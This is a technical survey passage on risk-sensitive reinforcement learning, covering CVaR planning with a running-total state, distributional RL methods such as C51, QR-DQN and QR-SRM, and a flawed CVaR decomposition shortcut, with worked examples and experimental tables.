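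In their numerical example, a gambler starts with 5 and plays five rounds of a casino game, winning the stake with probability 0.8 in each round and losing it otherwise. Betting everything every time maximises the mean, but the gambler ends with 160 in about a third of runs and nothing in the rest. This is still the best policy under CVaR at a level of 0.88, while at 0.025 the best policy is never to bet. At levels in between, the gambler stakes part of the money. At a level of 0.72, the planned policy averaged 16.7 over the worst 72% of 100,000 simulated runs, compared with 9.1 for betting everything.

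### The variance penalty and other criteria

The same device works for the variance penalty. The average squared distance from any number m is the variance plus (E[G] − m)², so it is smallest when m equals the mean. Hence

E[G] − k × Var[G] = maximum over m of E[G − k(G − m)²]

For a fixed m, this is again the average of a fixed function of the return. With k = 0.1 and m = 10, Safe scores 0.4 after a loss and Risky scores 0.8. After a win, Safe scores 12.4 and Risky scores 8.8. So the agent gambles only after a loss, and its average is (0.8 + 12.4)/2 = 6.6, the best variance-penalised score in the two-stage problem. Setting m to 9 or 11 lowers the average to 6.5.

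This does not contradict Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proof that the problem is NP-hard, because the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an agent can collect or skip rewards of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 over ten steps, it can finish with any of 1,024 totals, compared with only 11 if each reward is 1. The method is therefore practical for small whole-number rewards, and otherwise the planner has to round.

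CVaR and the variance penalty are both special cases of

maximum over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }

with u(x) = min(x, 0)/a for CVaR and u(x) = x − kx² for the variance penalty. Exponential utility fits as well, with u(x) = (1 − exp(−Lx))/L. The general form is known as the optimized certainty equivalent, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024), in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, organise their overview of the field around it. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same two-level construction for static risk measures, with an outer parameter in place of b and a state that tracks the accumulated cost.

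Spectral measures need slightly more work because each CVaR term needs its own threshold. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at ¼ has one such term. With its threshold b = 4, the agent maximises the average of G/2 − 2 × max(4 − G, 0). After a loss, Safe scores 2 and Risky −1, and after a win, Safe scores 7 and Risky 8. The best plan is therefore to gamble only after a win. Its average score is 5, and adding b/2 gives 7, as in the earlier comparison of criteria. A weighted average of CVaRs at five levels would need a search over five thresholds, but the state would still contain only one running total. According to *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Bäuerle and Glauner extended the approach to spectral measures in 2021.

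### What a reward on the larger state can express

The final reward of −max(12 − G, 0)/a on the enlarged state makes "Risky only after a loss" the only optimal policy, which no Markov reward on the original state can do. But this reward does not express CVaR, because it ranks some of the other policies wrongly.

| Policy | CVaR, a = ½ | Score with b fixed at 12 | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Score with m fixed at 10 |
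|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Always Risky | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Risky only after a loss | 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Risky only after a win | 4 | 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

"Always Safe" and "Risky only after a win" have the same CVaR, but the reward with b = 12 scores the second one lower because 12 is the wrong threshold for that policy. The true score is the maximum over all thresholds, so a score with a fixed b or m can never exceed it, and the two are equal only for policies where that fixed value attains the maximum.

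None of this matters if the planner finds the best policy, but if training stops short, the reward may favour the worse of two imperfect policies. This is why Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly. It is therefore better to compare finished agents by their actual CVaR than by the reward they were trained on. The designer also can't write the reward in advance, because the right b depends on the return distribution of the best policy.

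### Discounting and the limits of the method

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Pires and colleagues, develops a general theory of planning with the running total, which they call "stock". The stock c can start at any value, and after each reward r it becomes

c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ converts the stock into the units of the current step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent has a target of 12, so its stock starts at −12. After a reward of 3, it is still 9 short in the units of the first step. Each unit of reward at the next step counts for only 0.9, so the agent needs 10 more, and its stock is −9/0.9 = −10. At every step, the stock plus the future return equals the starting stock plus the whole return, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the time.

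Their planner works like the ideal planner of Marthe and colleagues, but it stores a return distribution for each combination of state and stock and scores the distribution of "stock plus future return". It can therefore optimise the average of any function of the return, not just the mean and exponential utility, if the horizon is finite and there is no discounting. In general, the criterion must meet up to three conditions.

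*Indifference to mixtures.* If one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must also be at least as good when the starting point is random. This is slightly weaker than independence, since mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie. For example, suppose a criterion gives 1 to a policy that is certain not to end below zero, and 0 to every other policy. This criterion meets the condition, although it is not the average of any function of the return.

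*Indifference to the discount factor.* Multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their order. The condition is trivial without discounting.

*Lipschitz continuity* means that a small change in the return distribution can change the score only by a proportionately small amount. The theory requires this only when the horizon is infinite.

If either of the first two conditions fails, there is some problem in which the planner has the best possible return distributions and still picks a bad action. The third condition prevents endless delay. In Pires and colleagues' example, an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. The criterion is the probability that the discounted return is above zero. Taking the reward now makes this certain, but so does taking it a step later, because the discounted reward is still above zero. The two choices therefore tie at every step. If the planner always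 breaks the tie in favour of waiting, the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

The table applies the conditions to several functions of x, the return minus a target. A "yes" means that the theory guarantees success.

| Average to maximise | Finite horizon, no discounting | Finite horizon, discounting | Infinite horizon, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 0), for CVaR | yes | yes | yes |
| −\|x\|, distance from the target | yes | yes | yes |
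| −x², squared distance | yes | yes | no |
| 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | no |
| x − kx², for the variance penalty | yes | no | no |
| −exp(−Lx), exponential utility | yes | no | no |

Planning may still be possible when the answer is "no." Pires and colleagues leave open whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary, and they suspect that a different record would remove the condition on discounting. In earlier work by Bäuerle and Rieder, the agent tracks the discounted total and the current discount γᵗ separately, so it knows how much future rewards will count.

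CVaR itself is missing from the table because it fails the first condition. A planner that picked the action with the highest CVaR at ½ would play Safe after a loss even with the running total in its state. The enlarged state helps only if the planner maximises the average shortfall score for a fixed b and leaves the choice of b to the outer search.

Because the starting stock can be set to any value, one policy can serve many targets. Pires and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and maximises −|x|, where x is the starting stock plus the return. Without discounting, the agent collects three apples if the starting stock is −3 and two if it is −2. An ordinary reward function would have to be different for each target. The same approach can also enforce a minimum return. If the starting stock is set to the negative of that minimum, maximising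 the average of min(x, 0) finds a policy that always meets it, if one exists.

### Rewarding each step

So far the agent gets its whole reward at the end of the run, which makes learning slow. Pires and colleagues show how to spread the reward over the steps. If the function f to be averaged satisfies f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for some α, an ordinary agent with discount α can use the reward

αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

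where c and c′ are the stock before and after the step. Without discounting, α = 1 and the reward is simply the increase in f, like the square-root payments described earlier. They also prove that this kind of conversion is impossible for a criterion that is not an expected utility or is not indifferent to the discount factor.

For CVaR, f(c) = min(c, 0) and α = γ, and the reward becomes

min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0)

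Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, arrive at the same reward while trying to fix a weakness in the 2011 method. When the horizon is infinite, there is no last step at which to give the final reward. Bäuerle and Ott's Bellman equation then contains no rewards and only sets the current value equal to γ times the average value at the next step. A value of zero everywhere satisfies this equation, so a planner that starts from zero, as most do, never changes its estimate. The correct solution is unbounded, because the expected shortfall grows without limit as the target rises, and the original proof of convergence covers only starting guesses of a special shape.

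Muni and colleagues subtract the existing shortfall, so that the value measures how much of that shortfall the agent will remove. This quantity is bounded. Its Bellman equation has a single bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting guess.

When rewards are positive, the new reward equals the ordinary reward, except that anything beyond a running total of b doesn't count. With b = 12 in the two-stage problem, a win earns 10 and leaves a gap of 2 to b. Safe then earns 2, and Risky earns 2 only half the time, so Safe is better. After a loss the gap is still 12, so Risky is better, averaging 6 where Safe earns 4. The best policy earns 9 on average under the new reward, which leaves an average shortfall of 3 and a CVaR of 12 − 3/½ = 6.

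Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid with craters. Each step carries a penalty of 1, entering a crater carries a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They rounded the stock to one of 5,000 values and compared planning with a learning algorithm that is not given the probabilities. At low levels of a, both produced a higher CVaR than a policy that maximises the mean, and the robot took a longer route with fewer crater entries. The two methods' results matched closely except at levels between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes. The experiments used only problems small enough for a table to hold every value.

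### A shortcut that failed

The running total can take any value in a wide range, and for years many researchers thought tracking it took too much computation. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed tracking the CVaR level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They claimed that their method found the best policy and that a single calculation solved the problem for every level.

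The method treats CVaR as the lowest mean that an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities. Pflug and Pichler showed how to divide these changes into steps. If the current level is y and the opponent makes a next state ξ times as likely, the level there becomes y × ξ. For a fixed policy, the current CVaR is the lowest average the opponent can produce from the CVaRs at the next states, each at its new level. Chow and colleagues then turned this into a Bellman equation by letting the agent choose the best action for each state and level.

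In the two-stage problem, the equation gives the right answer, 6. The levels are 1 after a loss and 0 after a win, the same as in the precommitted approach.

Hau and colleagues found a problem of similar size in which the equation gives the wrong answer. The agent moves with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 10 or to a state where it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble. The gamble gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. At a = ½, an agent that takes the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0. If it gambles, the worst half of its runs consists of the 20% that end at −50 and 30% that end at 10, so its CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the equation gives 4, no matter how finely the planner divides the levels.

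The shortcut lets the agent pick its action after seeing w, the probability that the opponent gives to the choice state, whereas a real agent must commit to one action there before the opponent responds. If the agent has committed to the sure 0, the mean is 10 × (1 − w), and the opponent lowers it to 0 by setting w = 1. Under the shortcut, the agent would respond to w = 1 by gambling, because the gamble's mean is 40. The opponent instead does best at w = 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 and the overall mean is 4. Because the two actions tie there, a planner using the shortcut might select the gamble and report a CVaR of 4 for a policy whose actual CVaR is −14.

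Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids this problem because it swaps the order of two maximisations, which is always valid, whereas the shortcut swaps a maximisation with a minimisation, which can raise the result. Hau and colleagues show that tracking the level does work for VaR, which can be written as a maximum over ways of dividing up the level. A similar published method for EVaR was wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy.

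Several other papers had built on the shortcut before the counterexample appeared in 2023, including one that applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the method correctly evaluates a fixed policy that ignores the level. They credit Chow's comments with inspiring their paper.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when the reported value differs from the policy's real CVaR. Each of the opponent's worst cases assigns a level to every point in every run. The reported value is correct exactly when, in some worst case, these levels are consistent with each other and the policy takes the same actions at these levels as it took in the runs.

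In the counterexample, suppose the policy takes the sure 0 at levels up to 0.6 and gambles above that. The calculation assigns level 0.6 to the choice state, so the agent takes the sure 0. The worst half of its runs then consists of all the runs through that state, which corresponds to level 1 there. But the policy gambles at level 1, so no consistent assignment exists. Godbout and Durand also prove that the reported value is never below the real CVaR. This is the worse direction for an error in safety work, because the planner's errors can only make a policy look safer than it is.

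They also disprove the claim that a single policy can be optimal for every starting level. In a version of the problem with three actions, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each require a different action in the choice state, but all three lead to level 0.5 there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level cannot distinguish these cases, so no algorithm can find one that is optimal for all three.

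A running-total planner can cover every level of risk in a single calculation, although Godbout and Durand say that running-total methods train a separate policy for each level and conclude that designers should do the same. Muni and colleagues compute the best action for every combination of state and stock, then look up the right starting stock for each level. Different levels usually start from different stocks, and when two levels share a stock, the same policy is optimal for both.

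### What the running total costs

The main cost is the size of the enlarged state. In the robot experiment, 5,000 stock values made the table 5,000 times larger. Rounding also introduces errors, which can build up over a long run and count 1/a times in the CVaR. Muni and colleagues prove that with a grid spacing of Δ, the error in the best CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ) × a)

With γ = 0.99 and a = 0.05, this is 1,980 times the spacing. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take about 400,000 grid values. This is a worst-case figure, and the real error may be far smaller. A planner can check this by rounding the stock down in one calculation and up in another, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the best CVaR. In the robot experiment, the gap between the bounds shrank towards zero as the grid became finer.

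Searching over thresholds adds less computation. If the planner has already computed values for every starting stock, it can try another threshold by looking up a number. If the grid would be too large, the planner can track only the totals reachable from one starting stock, but then it has to solve a new planning problem for each threshold. In the casino example, where the stakes are whole numbers, the possible thresholds run from 0 to 400.

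## Learning the distribution of returns

For the planning methods so far, the agent must know the problem's probabilities, but usually it has to learn from runs. Ordinary methods such as Q-learning estimate the mean return of each action in each state. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole return distribution, from which the agent can calculate a CVaR or any other score. However, the obvious way of acting on these scores can produce the wrong policy, even when the estimates are perfect.

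### The distributional Bellman equation

Write Z(s, a) for the random return from taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy. Then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γ × Z(S′, A′)

where R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the policy's action there. All three can be random, and so can the return that follows. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy.

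In the two-stage problem, the return from the choice state is 4 for Safe, and 0 or 12 for Risky. If the agent always plays Risky, the return is 0 or 12 from the loss state and 10 or 22 from the win state. The return distribution at the start is an equal mixture of these two, so returns of 0, 10, 12 and 22 are equally likely.

The equation is decades old, and researchers had already used it for risk-sensitive learning when Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that return distributions are worth learning for their own sake. They prove that for a fixed policy, each application of the equation to a guess shrinks its distance from the true distributions to at most γ times what it was. They measure this distance with the Wasserstein metric, which in its simplest form is the average gap between matching quantiles.

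When the agent also improves its policy, the estimated means still converge, but the estimated distributions may not. In one example, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1. Both have mean 0, and if the agent breaks the tie in a way that depends on its current estimates, the estimated distribution one step earlier can alternate forever between those of the two options. This doesn't harm an agent that maximises the mean, but a designer who uses these estimates to measure the tail would get a different answer at each update.

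The distributions also describe only the randomness of the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about it. An agent that has tried a dangerous action twice without an accident may have learned a narrow, favourable distribution for it.

### Three ways to store a distribution

In most problems, an agent cannot store these distributions exactly, because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible rewards at each of 70 steps, there may be 2⁷⁰ different returns, or about 10²¹.

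The C51 algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues fixes a list of 51 possible returns and learns their probabilities. For Atari games, the list runs from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. After observing a reward r, the algorithm computes r + γz for every listed return z. The result usually falls between two listed returns, so the algorithm divides the probability of z at the next state between them, giving more to the nearer one. It then trains a neural network to predict the resulting probabilities. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland et al., 2018) later proved that a sample-based method of this type converges.

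Dividing the probability between neighboring values on the list preserves the mean but distorts the risk. If the list is 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, a certain return of 12 becomes a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 15. The mean is still 12, but the CVaR at ½ drops from 12 to 10. Returns beyond the ends of the list are a worse problem, because the algorithm moves them to the nearest end. With a list from −10 to 10, a loss of 1,000 counts as a loss of 10, so a designer who cares about disasters has to know in advance how large they could be.

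QR-DQN, which Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It represents a distribution by N estimates θ₁, …, θ_N, each with probability 1/N. Estimate i is the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), so with N = 4 the levels are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. In its simplest form, the update after a reward r is

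θᵢ ← θᵢ + η × (τᵢ − 1[r + γz′ < θᵢ])

Here η is the step size, z′ is a random draw from the estimated distribution at the next state, and the bracket equals 1 if the sampled return is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. An estimate therefore moves up by ητᵢ or down by η(1 − τᵢ). These movements balance when a fraction τᵢ of returns falls below the estimate, which makes it the τᵢ-quantile.

Suppose the agent plays Risky in the choice state, its current estimates are 2, 4, 8 and 10, and η = 0.8. It receives 0 in one run and 12 in a later run.

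| Level | Estimate before | After a return of 0 | After a return of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3/8 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 5/8 | 8 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| 7/8 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

The two lower estimates have fallen and the two upper ones have risen. Over many runs with a small step size, the four estimates approach 0, 0, 12 and 12.

The size of each movement does not depend on how far the sampled return is from the estimate. A first return of −1,000 would have lowered the bottom estimate by 0.7, the same amount as the return of 0 did. This keeps learning stable, but the agent may have to experience many disasters to learn how bad they are.

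The update follows the slope of the quantile-regression loss, which multiplies the error by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. (Dabney and colleagues swap these weights in their prose, but their formula is correct.) In practice, they compare every estimate with every quantile at the next state instead of drawing one sample. They use 200 quantiles and a version of the loss that is smooth near zero.

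Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take the quantile level as an input. *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, 2022) describes a network that encodes the state and the level separately, multiplies the two encodings element by element, and turns the product into one quantile estimate per action. The agent can then sample any levels. To estimate a CVaR at ¼, for example, it averages the outputs at random levels between 0 and ¼.

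### How many quantiles are enough

Marthe and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, bound the error from storing only N quantiles when evaluating a fixed policy. If the possible returns span a range Δ, replacing the true distribution by N quantiles moves it by a Wasserstein distance of at most Δ/(2N). These errors add up over H steps. If each reward spans a range D, then Δ is at most HD, and the total distance is at most H²D/(2N). Calculating a CVaR at level a can magnify this by up to 1/a, so

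error in the CVaR ≤ H²D / (2Na)

They tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps with a single action, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 1,000 quantiles, the bound on the distance is 70²/2,000 = 2.45, and the measured distance was about half that. The errors in the CVaR at 0.1 and 0.25 grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but stayed well below the bound.

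This guarantee is weak because it allows an error of 24.5 when the true CVaR at 0.1 in this chain is about 28. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take 24,500 quantiles.

Quantile estimates can miss rare disasters entirely. Suppose again that one run in 200 loses 1,000 and the others end at 0. With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.25%, so the lowest estimate is −1,000 and the disaster is visible. If the agent uses only 50, the lowest level is 1% and every estimate is 0. With N quantiles, the estimates can miss any outcome with probability below 1/(2N), even with unlimited data. Designers should therefore choose N based on the probability of the relevant disaster.

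### Why distributions help agents that maximise the mean

C51 and QR-DQN became popular because they scored higher on Atari games, not because they avoided risk. In the main experiments, both chose the action whose learned return distribution had the highest mean. Across 57 games, the median score as a percentage of a human baseline was 79% for DQN (a standard method that learns only means), 178% for C51 and 211% for QR-DQN. According to *QUOTA* (2018), IQN improved performance further.

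The reason this works is not obvious. If the agent stores its estimates in a table and moves each distribution part of the way towards its target, C51's means change exactly as in ordinary Q-learning, as long as all returns stay within the list. The advantage must therefore come mostly from how distributions interact with neural networks or other approximations.

Bellemare and colleagues suggest several explanations. Predicting many probabilities gives the network more to learn from than predicting one average. It also lets the network represent distinct outcomes separately. In the game Space Invaders, the learned distributions for three actions that fired too early put substantial probability on a return of 0, because firing then led to losing the game. A network that predicts only the mean averages this with the much higher return from surviving. Learning distributions may also reduce the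 effect of policy changes during training.

None of these explanations is established. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concludes that a better-behaved loss function cannot by itself account for C51's performance. The paper's own distributional algorithm has a worse performance guarantee than one that learns only the mean. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers the benefit in deep reinforcement learning hard to dispute, but notes that nearly all the evidence comes from that setting. High game scores are not evidence that the learned tails are accurate, which matters to anyone concerned with risk.

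### The greedy CVaR mistake

Risk criteria are simple to compute from the learned quantiles. The mean is their average, and the CVaR at level a is the average of the lowest aN of them. If the estimates for Risky are 0, 0, 12 and 12, its CVaR is 0 at ½ and 4 at ¾, and its mean is 6. For a spectral measure, the agent gives more weight to the lower quantiles, and for exponential utility, it averages −exp(−Lθᵢ) over all of them.

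Several published methods replace the mean with the CVaR and, in every state, pick the action with the highest score. In the choice state of the two-stage problem, an agent using CVaR at ½ scores Safe at 4 and Risky at 0, so it always plays Safe, like the planner that stored exact distributions. The resulting CVaR is 4, although 6 is possible.

More data or more quantiles would not help, because even exact distributions cover only future rewards. The mean and exponential utility do not have this problem.

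Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that greedy selection can miss the best policy even when that policy needs no memory. In a version of their example, a run has a 0.4 probability of ending immediately with a reward of 1. Otherwise the agent chooses between a sure 0.01 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The gamble's CVaR at ½ is 0, so the greedy agent takes the 0.01, which gives a CVaR of 0.01 over whole runs. If the agent always gambled, only 36% of runs would end at 0, and the CVaR over whole runs would be 0.28.

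Greedy selection doesn't optimise nested CVaR either. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.01 or enter a process that offers up to two chances to win 1, each with probability 0.4, and stops after a win. The process again ends at 0 in 36% of runs, so its CVaR at ½ is 0.28 and the greedy agent enters. Nested CVaR at ½ counts only the worse half of each draw and values the process at 0, so an agent optimising it would take the 0.01. A designer who uses greedy selection therefore has no clear description of what the agent is optimising.

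### Tracking a threshold during each run

Lim and Malik keep the learned distributions and change how the agent chooses actions. At the start of a run, the agent picks the action with the highest CVaR and sets a threshold b equal to the VaR of that action's return. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to (b − r)/γ. From then on, it picks the action whose return has the smallest average shortfall below b. It calculates this shortfall from the learned quantiles.

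If the agent has learned the return distributions of the best policy in the two-stage problem, its VaR at the start is 12. Using 12 as its threshold, it gambles only after a loss, as the running-total planner did, and gets the best possible CVaR of 6.

But the threshold comes from the agent's own estimates, so an agent that starts cautiously can stay cautious. If it has always played Safe, its VaR is 4, which sets b = 4. Safe then reaches the threshold after a loss, while Risky falls short by 2 on average, so the agent plays Safe again and the threshold stays at 4. The agent is stuck on the flat stretch between b = 4 and b = 8, which can also trap a planner searching over thresholds.

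The method also stores only one distribution for each state and action, even though the agent's later choices may depend on b. Suppose both opening branches pass through the same corridor before the choice state. Under the best policy, the return from the corridor is 0 or 12 after a loss and 4 after a win. The agent stores a mixture of these returns and adds it to both branches, so it would estimate a CVaR of 4.5 for a policy whose actual CVaR is 6.

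Lim and Malik's guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that some Markov policy is optimal. Even with this assumption, they do not establish that learning converges to that policy. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) makes the same criticism and objects that the method works only for CVaR. It proposes TQL, an alternative for general risk measures, and gives a convergence result.

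In experiments, threshold tracking did better than greedy selection. One task has three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Among policies that ignore past rewards, always taking the riskier option is best at CVaR levels above about 0.63. But at the last choice, the greedy agent takes the safer option at any level below about 0.83. The last reward looks riskier alone than as part of the total, because good and bad luck partly cancel over three rewards.

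Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using prices of ten large US companies. They estimated a price simulator from 2005–2015 data and tested the agents on real prices from 2016–2019. Threshold tracking had a higher CVaR than greedy selection, especially at low levels. They also trained agents on the Atari game Asterix for CVaR at level 0.25, with three random seeds. The threshold-tracking agents had more concentrated returns and a better CVaR overall, whereas the greedy agents had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than ordinary risk-neutral agents. Three seeds of one game are weak evidence, and Lim and Malik note that longer training might change the result.

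### Learning spectral measures

Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to spectral measures and give the network the information it lacked. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, adds both the running total and the current discount to the state, so the agent can learn a different distribution for each history that matters. It alternates between two steps:

1. Take the quantiles of the return from the start state as thresholds, and combine the shortfalls below them into a single utility function, with weights that depend on the spectral measure.
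2. Keep this function fixed and learn the policy with the highest average utility. Then return to step 1 with the new policy's quantiles.

Using the current quantiles avoids a computationally heavy search over many thresholds. Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next if step 2 finds the best policy each time, but they do not prove that it reaches the best possible value. For CVaR at ½ in the two-stage problem, an agent that starts with "Always Safe" can stay stuck at 4, as before. Restarting training from several different policies is a sensible precaution.

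The learned distributions also help a designer understand the finished agent. Moghimi and Ku derive a formula for the CVaR level that the agent is effectively using later in a run. Apart from a correction for jumps in the distribution, this level is the probability that the remaining return is at or below the remaining threshold. Under the best policy in the two-stage problem, the level is 1 after a loss and 0 after a win, as in the precommitted approach.

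The experimental results are mixed. In a simulated trading task, agents trained to maximize CVaR at level 0.5 achieved a CVaR of 0.27 with QR-SRM and 0.14 with greedy selection. At level 0.2, the greedy agent did slightly better, scoring −0.17 to QR-SRM's −0.21, but had a lower mean return. Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing with random wind, was the harder test. The table gives averages over training runs, ± standard deviations.

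| Method and training criterion | Mean return | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 32.7 ± 9.0 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| Greedy selection, CVaR at 0.2 | 18.5 ± 22.1 | −18.8 ± 31.7 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
| QR-SRM, half mean and half CVaR at 0.2 | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

The agent trained on the mixed criterion had the best tail and nearly the best mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to the fact that training on CVaR alone discards information from good outcomes. But the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and QR-SRM had a better CVaR when trained on the mean than when trained on CVaR. These results support including the mean in the objective, but they don't show that training on CVaR reliably improves the tail in a task of this difficulty.

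### An agent that takes the running total as input

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* introduces DηN (pronounced "din"), a version of QR-DQN that takes the running total, or stock, as an extra input. One part of the network processes the image of the environment, a small part processes the stock, and the network adds their outputs. It then predicts the quantiles of the future return for each action. The agent picks the action with the highest average of f(stock + future return), where f is the designer's utility function.

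Pires and colleagues first tested whether one trained agent could produce different returns on request. In a four-by-four grid with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, they used f(x) = −|x| and set the starting stock to the negative of the desired return. For targets between −8 and 7, the average error over 30 training runs was at most 0.15. In another grid, with a reward of 2 and a discount factor of ½, the agent achieved target returns of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 by waiting before it collected the reward.

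For CVaR, they used f(x) = min(x, 0) and a grid with two exits. The safe exit gives a reward of 1. The risky exit gives a reward of 3, but the agent must first cross a cell that gives a reward of −2 half of the time. The same trained agent handled all CVaR levels, and only the starting stock changed. It went to the safe exit at low levels and chose the risky exit more often at higher levels.

This is a fairly weak test of caution, because an agent that wrongly took the risk would lose almost nothing. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.997, the safe exit is worth 0.994 and the risky one is worth 0.988 even with bad luck.

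In some runs of the experiment, the agent got a return of zero, which is never optimal. Pires and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned quantiles sometimes made every action appear to reach the threshold, so the actions tied and the agent moved at random. While it did, repeated division by γ pushed the negative stock further below zero, until no achievable return could make up for it.

In another experiment, a heavy penalty magnified small errors. The agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a minimum, and each unit of shortfall was penalized 50 times as heavily as a step. With the minimum at −6, a three-step route was allowed, but the agent took 4.9 steps on average. Raising the penalty to 500 times would not have affected a perfect agent, but this agent's average rose to 6.5 steps. Since CVaR at a low level also puts a heavy weight on shortfalls, similar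 errors could make a CVaR agent needlessly cautious.

The largest test used the Atari game Pong, in which a player gains or loses a point whenever the ball gets past a paddle. The agent had to aim to finish with a chosen discounted score, not the highest possible one, so it sometimes had to let its opponent win points. The results are averages over 12 training runs.

| Target score | Average score | Average error |
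|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target except 4, and Pires and colleagues suspect it had too little useful training data for that target. They also cut each game to 25 seconds. With their discount factor, a point scored after 25 seconds counts as only about 0.32 of a point, and later points would hardly have affected the objective.

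These results depended on a technique called stock editing. The stock does not affect how the game behaves, so a recorded sequence of moves is valid for any starting stock. Before each update, the algorithm gives the recorded sequences new random starting stocks and recalculates the stocks that follow. Without this, the agent did not learn to hit the targets. The Pong experiment shows that a network can use the running total in a game it sees only as images, but it did not test whether the agent could limit its worst returns.

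### Results from 2026

The learning algorithm of Muni and colleagues extends this idea by updating its estimates for all 5,000 stock values after every real step. It can do this because it can calculate what the next stock would have been for each value. With the stock in the state and their per-step reward, the agent only has to learn a mean, as in ordinary Q-learning, so it doesn't need a return distribution. Muni and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the solution of the rounded problem if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In their crater-crossing task, learning had converged after 50,000 training iterations.

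Muni and colleagues describe two other recent approaches. Kim and Min (2026) learn a tail value and a tail probability instead of a full distribution, but their method covers only finite horizons. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2025; journal version 2026) shows how to plan for criteria that depend on the distribution of the total reward by enlarging the decision problem. According to Muni and colleagues, this formulation still gives the agent its reward only at the end of the run.

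A table of means on the enlarged state is therefore enough for CVaR in a small problem. It avoids both the error from storing a limited number of quantiles and the problem of a self-confirming threshold. A learned distribution is more useful when the designer wants to try several criteria on one agent or inspect the predicted tail of returns. Muni and colleagues leave combining their method with neural networks to future work.

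## Training on rare bad outcomes and checking the result

An agent's worst outcomes are rare, so it has few chances to learn from them. At a CVaR level of 0.01, a batch of 1,000 has only ten runs in the tail, and a method that learns from the tail alone discards the other 990. This problem is clearest in policy gradients, a common way to optimise CVaR with neural networks.

### The CVaR policy gradient

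A policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and moves them in the direction that raises the score. Write p(run) for the probability of a run under the current policy. For the mean return,

gradient of E[G] = E[(G − c) × ∇ log p(run)]

Here ∇ log p(run) is the direction to move θ in to make the run more likely, and c can be any constant. Runs that return more than c become more likely, and the others become less likely. The agent can calculate ∇ log p(run) from its own action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on θ.

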